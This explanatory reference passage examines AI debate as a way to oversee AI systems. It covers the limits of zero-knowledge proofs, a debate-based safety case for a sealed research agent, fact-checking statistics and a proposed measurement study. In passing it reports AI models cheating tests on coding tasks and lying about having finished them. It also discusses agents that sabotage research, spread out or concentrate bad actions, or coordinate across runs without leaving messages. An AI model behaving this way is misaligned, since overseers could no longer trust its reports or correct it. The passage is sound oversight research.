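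Banks, telephone companies and the people who received a message can also contradict a litigant who lies about what they knew. But in AI debate, the developer may have the only copy of a debater's private reasoning and activations. When Alice uses an outside service, though, that service may have a record of what she asked and what it answered.

Experimenters have a big advantage over courts because they can record everything a debater reads and writes. They can also restart it from any saved point, as in the AI debate version of cross-examination, while a court has to rely on what a witness remembers and is willing to say. But a complete log doesn't show what the debater's weights contain, so it can't prove that Alice doesn't know something she might have learned in training.

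### Proving a claim without revealing the evidence

Disclosing evidence can do harm even when the debater is honest, for example by revealing a patient's medical records or the secret structure of a new drug. This gives debaters an innocent reason for silence, which weakens the adverse inference. In a version of the seller example that follows work by Robert Verrecchia (1983), every seller has proof, but showing it costs 10. A seller with quality 20 gains nothing by disclosing, because he would be left with 10 after the cost, and buyers already pay a silent seller 10. Everyone below 20 therefore stays silent, although the buyers know they all have proof.

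Cryptographers can sometimes avoid this drawback with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a checker that a claim is true without revealing anything else. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) asked whether such a proof is always possible when checking a claim requires an outside judgment or measurement, such as a physician's opinion or a laboratory test. They model the outside source as an oracle, as complexity theorists do with a human judge.

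They prove that it isn't always possible. Suppose Alice says she has a molecule that passes m laboratory tests, and wants to keep its structure secret. In their model, there are 2^m possible molecules, and each has an independent one-half chance of passing each test. The chance that no molecule passes every test is about 37%, and nobody can feasibly find one that does without Alice's help.

1. A liar picks a molecule at random and pretends that it passed every test. It then sends exactly the messages that an honest debater would send about that molecule.
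2. If the checker never tests that molecule, it sees the same thing whether the claim is true or false. It must therefore either reject some true claims or accept some false ones.
3. To avoid this, the checker has to run at least one test on the molecule. It can do that only if it knows the structure, so the secret is out.

The proof allows both Alice and the checker to spend much longer than the original computation took. It also requires much less privacy than zero knowledge, since the checker may learn part of the secret as long as it can't recover the whole molecule or find another that passes. If a protocol almost never makes mistakes, someone with the checker's records can still recover a passing molecule with probability at least about 36%.

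Adding a second debater doesn't help keep the molecule secret. If both debaters know it, a dishonest one can tell the judge. For the case where only Alice knows it, Chiesa and colleagues treat an honest Bob and the judge as a single checker, because the two could share what they learn. Any debate that kept the secret from both would give a private proof with one debater, which the theorem rules out.

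This result shows only that no method works for every computation with an oracle, so some particular claims about drugs or patients may still have private proofs. It also relies on random test results, whereas real molecules with similar structures often behave alike. The version for debate assumes that an honest Bob is limited to polynomial time, which is reasonable for real AI systems, but it doesn't cover debates in which he needs more.

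Chiesa and colleagues also describe a way around the problem. The laboratory digitally signs each test and its result. Alice then proves in zero knowledge that she has a molecule and a set of validly signed results showing that it passed. The judge can check the proof without running a test, seeing the molecule's structure, or relying on an honest opponent. The method assumes that there are collision-resistant hash functions, for which nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output.

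The laboratory still sees the molecule, and everyone has to trust it to sign only genuine results and to keep its signing key and Alice's secret safe. German courts will likewise have to let someone other than the owner see a trade secret under the new product liability law, which according to A&O Shearman protects such secrets through expert review.

Signatures can help Alice prove that a favourable result is genuine, but they don't make her reveal an unfavourable one. If she tested 20 samples of the same drug and 19 failed, she could prove that one passed and say nothing about the others. The judge would need either a report from the laboratory of how many tests it ran for her, or a rule requiring her to register each test before she knows the result.

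## How often such claims arise in realistic oversight

Disclosure rules and the other remedies take work and can make honest debaters lose, so it matters how often people would need them. Nobody appears to have measured this directly. In 2025, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* still listed as open questions whether obfuscated arguments occur in practice as predicted and whether many questions about AI research are hard to settle by step-by-step argument.

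### What to count

Suppose an AI system answers 1,000 questions, and for 300 of them an honest opponent could not find a short refutation if the answer were false. The system gets 100 answers wrong, including 20 of these 300. These hard-to-refute answers then make up 30% of all answers but only 20% of the false ones. If each of those 20 mistakes costs $50,000 and each of the other 80 costs $1,000, the 20 account for 93% of the total cost.

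Training can change these shares. Suppose an opponent can refute 80 of 100 mistakes, and debate training removes 90% of those 80 and none of the others. That leaves 28 mistakes, 20 of which (71%) no opponent can refute. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about research by AI agents, where training on human approval leaves the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch. A count made before debate training could therefore greatly understate the share of irrefutable mistakes afterwards.

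### The claims in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. In the 2025 sketch, an AI company has an agent do AI research in a sealed data centre. A run might last 12 hours and replace one or two weeks of human work. The agent sends out a paper, and the developers reset the data centre. The safety case has four key claims.

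1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game about as well as possible.
2. A system that plays this well rarely gives wrong answers.
3. The error rate stays low during use, because debate training continues.
4. The agent can't cause an unacceptable outcome with so few errors.

Each key claim depends on narrower claims and assumptions. The table lists the main ones, with our judgment, not the sketch's, of whether an honest opponent could refute each if it were false.

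| Claim | What would refute it | Short? | Findable? | Open to both sides? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training has levelled off | More training that raises the reward | Yes | Yes | Yes, if both can run the training |
| The debaters aren't avoiding a much better strategy | A strategy that earns much more | Yes | Uncertain | Not if only the debater avoiding it knows it |
| The protocol gives the result that a complete debate would | An error in the mathematical proof | Usually | Often | Yes |
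| Small errors in parts of an argument don't change its conclusion | A few small errors that do | Yes | Yes, for a given argument | Yes |
| A complete debate usually reaches the truth | A sample with too many wrong results | Yes | Only on questions people can check | Yes |
| Human judges have little systematic bias | A mistake that judges make consistently | Yes | Only on questions people can check | Yes |
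| The error rate stays low during use | A sample with too many wrong answers | Yes | Only on questions people can check | Yes, with shared records |
| Sabotage takes at least Z bad actions | A way to do it with fewer | Yes | Uncertain | Not if only a saboteur knows it |
| Separate runs can't coordinate | A message that one run left for another | Yes | Usually, in complete logs | Yes, with shared logs |
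| Nobody has overlooked another way to fail | A way that the developers overlooked | Yes | Uncertain | Not always |

Outside researchers have already refuted one claim about a proof by finding the error in the main theorem on prover-estimator debate, the protocol the sketch relies on.

The claims about avoided strategies, sabotage and overlooked failures are universal, so a single counterexample would refute any of them. But the system under examination may be best placed to identify that counterexample. The sketch states that its authors don't yet know how to get robust evidence that debaters aren't avoiding good strategies.

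An opponent has to show that particular answers are wrong to refute the claims about truth, bias and error rates, and people need debate for exactly the questions where they can't tell whether an answer is wrong. The sketch suggests testing judges on subjects such as mathematics, but the results may not carry over to questions that people can't check.

The claim about coordination is only partly refutable. Logs would show a message between runs, but the sketch also includes the possibility that copies of one system coordinate without communicating, which no log would record.

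Counting rows in this table wouldn't show how often such claims arise, because anyone could split one claim into three or merge three into one. The claims also aren't equally important. But the safety case needs all four key claims, so a single false claim that nobody can refute could make an unsafe system look safe.

### Four ordinary tasks

Most oversight concerns more ordinary work. The next table gives one easy and one hard claim for each of four tasks. The sorting is again this reference's own.

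| Task | Easy to refute if false | Hard to refute if false |
|---|---|---|
| Code review | "I didn't change the tests" | "This change adds no security hole", because the input that exposes the hole may be hard to find |
| Literature summary | "This paper supports the claim" | "No study has found otherwise", because a company may hold the only copy of an unpublished study |
| Research result | "This code produces the reported figures" | "I chose this analysis before seeing the results", because only the researcher's own records may show otherwise |
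| System card | "The model failed every task in this test" | "The model lacks this ability", because somebody has to find the prompt or training that brings it out |

AI systems still make many false claims that an opponent can easily refute. Bowkis and colleagues cite company figures showing that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time by default, and that GPT-5.5 lied about having completed the task in 29% of samples. An opponent who can read the tests and run the code can expose both. Bowkis and colleagues agree that many current errors are fairly easy to catch, but expect this to change as people give AI agents work that is harder to verify.

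Some errors are hard to notice but easy to show once someone has found them. In one example, a research agent saves a test for scheming as "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. The file name alone is enough to refute the claim that the experiment was sound, but a reviewer might not think to check it, because a human researcher probably wouldn't make that mistake.

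A small change in a claim can also make it much harder to refute. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI agent that defends a statistical assumption by saying that most published papers support it. Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers do. If fewer than half really do, at least 17 of her 66 must be wrong, so her opponent Bob has a 96% chance of finding a wrong one by checking ten at random. But if Alice says that 50 of 99 papers support the assumption, a single wrong paper can make her conclusion false, and checking ten of the 50 at random would find it only 20% of the time.

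Their protocol lets Bob win by showing that Alice's argument is this sensitive to small errors. This protects the judge from a false claim of "50 of 99", but it also prevents an honest Alice from using a true one. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol that treats human judgments as a black box can do substantially better for such arguments.

Unsupported claims are hard to count, even in easy cases. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) describes an audit of 2,000 claims made by Reddit's AI search tool. One automatic checker found no support for 28.8% of the claims in the evidence the tool had retrieved, and another found none for 11.0%. They agreed that only 8.7% lacked support. An unsupported claim may still be true, so these figures don't measure how many claims were false.

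### What fact-checkers do without counter-evidence

Fact-checking provides the closest available evidence on how often false claims lack a refutation. In *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022) took 100 claims that the fact-checking websites PolitiFact and Snopes had rated false or mostly false. They set aside 25 that involved things like manipulated images or scam websites, and classified the other 75 by the main way fact-checkers had refuted them.

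| Main method | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that the claim itself can't be true | 20 | 26.7% |
| Evidence against the claimant's reason for making it | 35 | 46.7% |
| Evidence that it came from an unreliable source, such as satire | 14 | 18.7% |
| Absence of any trustworthy support | 5 | 6.7% |
| Expert statements alone | 1 | 1.3% |

One of their examples is the false claim that making COVID-19 vaccines could kill half a million sharks. Before fact-checkers looked into it, no reliable source had said that vaccine production would not kill sharks, because nobody had a reason to say so. The fact-checkers instead found that the claim was based on a false belief that the vaccines used squalene, which is harvested from sharks.

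Disproving someone's reason for a claim doesn't disprove the claim, since people sometimes believe true things for bad reasons. Only one method in the table clearly produces a refutation, meaning evidence that the procedure H would accept, and it was used for 20 of the 75 claims (27%). With so few claims, sampling error alone means the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 18% to 38%.

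A liar might still lose with the other three quarters, because the judge can ask Alice how she knows and Bob can then attack her answer. For 49 of the 75 claims (65%), fact-checkers relied on knowing where the claim came from. Requiring debaters to state their sources would let Bob do the same, although a liar could invent a better reason than the one it actually had.

The sample also leaves out the hardest claims, because fact-checkers had reached a verdict on all 75. According to *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims* (2025), PolitiFact chooses claims partly because they are verifiable. Even so, a study cited by Glockner and colleagues classified 11% of the claims PolitiFact had checked as uncheckable.

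A refutation can also look easier to find in hindsight than it was when the claim first appeared. Glockner and colleagues examined 16,244 misinformation claims in a large dataset that supplied web search results as evidence. For 69.7% of the claims, those results included a fact-check or material that repeated one. When they inspected 100 of the remaining claims by hand, they found independent refuting evidence for only 15. A debater arguing about a new claim can't cite a fact-check that hasn't been written yet.

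In *AVeriTeC*, Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023) tried to avoid this problem by restricting annotators to evidence published before each claim. Their dataset has 4,568 real claims in three parts, and annotators labelled 6% to 9% of each part "not enough evidence". But the researchers had first removed predictions and personal opinions, and they later dropped any claim on which annotators still disagreed after a second attempt.

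The figure is far higher for CliniFact, a dataset of 1,970 claims about clinical research. According to *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026), 52% of the claims are labelled "not enough information" and another 19% "inconclusive". The dataset has no contradicted claims. In a collection of 214,646 fact-checks, *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) counts 19.4% as "not clear", but that category includes half-truths and claims that leave out context.

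These percentages depend too heavily on how people chose the claims to serve as estimates for AI oversight. Also, a claim without enough evidence may be true. AI overseers have some advantages over fact-checkers, since they can read logs, rerun code and question copies of the system. But training may push an AI system towards false claims that its overseers can't refute, which doesn't happen to most rumours.

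### How debate experiments choose their questions

To measure whether debate helps judges, researchers need questions with known answers, which excludes many of the claims an honest opponent would struggle to refute. Most debate experiments before the 2025 sketch used QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset where debaters can quote the passage that settles a question. Programming problems come with tests, and experiments on factual claims use claims that experts have already settled.

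Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, show how strong this selection can be even when the subject is controversial. They started with COVID-19 claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. They had GPT-4o screen the claims for several qualities, including whether they contained facts that reliable sources could verify, and told it to exclude claims that were vague or whose truth depended on the date. They then narrowed the set by hand to 121 claims, each either true or false.

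The researchers also gave the debaters sources to cite. They report that factual sources were "abundant and easy to retrieve", while finding misinformation often took a targeted search. The honest debater therefore usually had good evidence before the debate began.

Under these conditions, debate raised human judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. When a single AI adviser argued for a randomly chosen side, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. The experiment was designed to test whether debate can help people with strong prior beliefs, and this is good evidence that it can. But judges still misjudged about 30% of the claims when refutations were plentiful, and the experiment can't show how accurate they would be without refutations.

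Suppose judges are right 70% of the time when a refutation is available and can only guess when it isn't. If half of real questions lack a refutation, overall accuracy falls to 60%. It would fall further if liars were more persuasive than honest debaters on those questions.

The same selection affects other benchmarks. *FrontierScience* (2026), a test of expert-level scientific work, excluded questions when their writers and reviewers couldn't agree. Some of those questions may have been badly written, but others may have been impossible to settle with a short argument.

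The experiment on matters of opinion in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) avoided this selection, but it couldn't measure whether debate made judges more accurate because the questions had no right answers.

### Whether people can live with the errors

The 2025 sketch gives the most detailed argument that some unrefuted errors are acceptable. It assumes what Christiano called a low-stakes setting, where a few bad decisions can do only a little damage. Suppose no single decision can cause a loss greater than r, and developers retrain the system after every k decisions. With a perfect training signal, the total loss over T decisions, compared with a well-behaved system, grows at most in proportion to rk√T. The average loss per decision shrinks towards zero as T grows, because retraining corrects each new kind of mistake.

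Debate provides an imperfect signal. If the trained system still errs in a fraction ε of cases, the sketch adds a term proportional to rεT, which grows linearly with the number of decisions, T. With r = $100 and a million decisions, rεT is $100,000 if ε is 0.1% and $5 million if ε is 5%. False claims that no opponent can refute remain part of ε because training never penalises them. Under the low-stakes argument, these errors are therefore tolerable only if they are rare or cause little loss.

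As another safeguard, the sketch has the final paper debated several times and used only if it passes every time. If each debate independently has a 30% chance of exposing a flaw, ten debates have a 97% chance of exposing it. But a flawed paper will still pass all ten if nobody can find a refutation.

The fourth key claim depends on sabotage needing more bad actions than the agent can take in one run. If the agent takes 2,000 actions, each with an independent 0.1% chance of being bad, the chance of ten or more bad actions is about 1 in 20,000. But an average error rate doesn't guarantee that bad actions are independent. Over 1,000 such runs, the same rate allows 2,000 bad actions, and an agent with a hidden aim might concentrate them in a few runs. Resetting the data centre makes this harder if the agent can't recognise a good opportunity from the task itself.

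Another way to handle hard claims is to leave some questions unanswered. The sketch describes prover-estimator debate as giving no answer when a question lacks a stable argument. It concludes that the protocol could then be safe for all questions but useful only for some, and not very useful if too many relevant questions lack stable arguments.

Barnes and Christiano are more pessimistic. They distinguish knowledge gained by step-by-step reasoning from knowledge gained by learning patterns from many examples. Debate mainly checks step-by-step reasoning, so it may be unable to confirm an expert's well-founded intuition. They believe that for many important decisions, the supporting arguments are too large, or too easily undermined by a few mistakes, for debate to verify.

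They base this partly on their physics debates. One honest argument already had around 30 steps when they had written out less than half of it. A judge with a 1% chance of error on each of 30 steps has a 26% chance of making at least one error. But the experiments covered only a few physics questions, so they don't show how many important decisions have this problem.

Bowkis and colleagues challenge the low-stakes argument for AI safety research. In most fields, later experiments or failures in use expose mistakes. But if researchers wrongly conclude that a new AI system is safe, the company may deploy it before anybody discovers the error. They also describe how a safety assessment can be wrong even when all its evidence is correct. Suppose ten experiments each have a 10% chance of giving a misleading result. If they are independent, all ten will be misleading once in 10 billion cases. If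 all ten depend on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, it could happen one time in ten. Bob may have no false experiment to point to and may only be able to dispute how closely the experiments are related.

Buhl, Pfau and Irving co-wrote both this paper and the 2025 sketch, so the two don't represent opposing camps. The sketch classifies a sealed research agent as low-stakes based on what it can do during a run, while Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with what people do once they believe its research. A false result about more efficient data storage might waste a week, but one about whether the next system is safe could be catastrophic, even if both came from the same data centre.

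The pessimists and optimists also want different things from debate. Barnes and Christiano hoped for a method that would bring out everything a model knows, so every hard question counts against debate. The low-stakes argument requires only that the system rarely gives a false answer that matters, so "I don't know" is a success. That is reasonable when the judge can wait or choose a safer option, but it helps much less when a company has to decide this week whether to release a model, because releasing it and holding it back both have downsides.

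The remaining disagreement is a factual one about how many important decisions depend on claims that debate can't check, and how often people discover a mistake before it does serious damage.

### A study that would measure the frequency

A useful study would start with real decisions people made using AI systems, such as approving code, accepting a research result or releasing a model. Researchers would sample these decisions at random, regardless of whether anyone could check them, and list the claims each decision depended on. A random sample might contain too few high-stakes decisions to estimate the share of harm, so researchers would add more of them and correct for this when calculating shares.

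They would then need to find out which claims were false. For past decisions, later events may have revealed the answer. For recent ones, specialists could investigate a random sample of the claims, taking far more time than a debate allows. They would next test whether an opponent could have refuted each false claim at the time.

1. An honest team gets the claim, the evidence available when somebody made it, and the budget of an ordinary debater. The team doesn't know whether the claim is true.
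2. If the team finds no refutation, it gets ten or a hundred times the budget.
3. If it still fails, it gets the other side's private records.
4. The researchers show any refutation to judges, mixed with attempted refutations of true claims, to find out whether the judges can tell them apart.

If the larger budget helps the opponent refute the claim, the problem was limited computing power. If the records help, the problem was private information. If the specialists know of a refutation but judges can't distinguish it from a bad one, the problem is the judges or the lack of an accepted way to check refutations. If none of these turns up a refutation, the claim may have no short one, or everyone may have missed it.

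Estimating a share of around 20% to within five percentage points would require about 250 false claims. If one claim in ten is false, finding that many would require investigating about 2,500 claims. Several people would also need to classify each case independently, given how much the two automatic checkers of Reddit's answers disagreed.

Some claims would remain unsettled, and leaving them out could hide the cases the study was looking for. Suppose specialists settle 900 of 1,000 claims and find 90 false ones, 18 of which an opponent couldn't refute. If the 100 unsettled claims are all true, the opponent couldn't refute 20% of the false claims. If they are all false and the opponent couldn't refute any of them, the share is 62%. The researchers should report both figures. Planting false claims would avoid this uncertainty, but planted errors may be easier to find than real ones.

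The researchers should repeat the study after debate training, because training may remove the easy mistakes and leave the hard ones. They could also use Li and colleagues' method to measure how sensitive debaters' arguments are to small errors, which doesn't require knowing which claims are false. But a fragile argument wouldn't prove that debate couldn't settle the claim, because Alice might have a sturdier one she hadn't tried.
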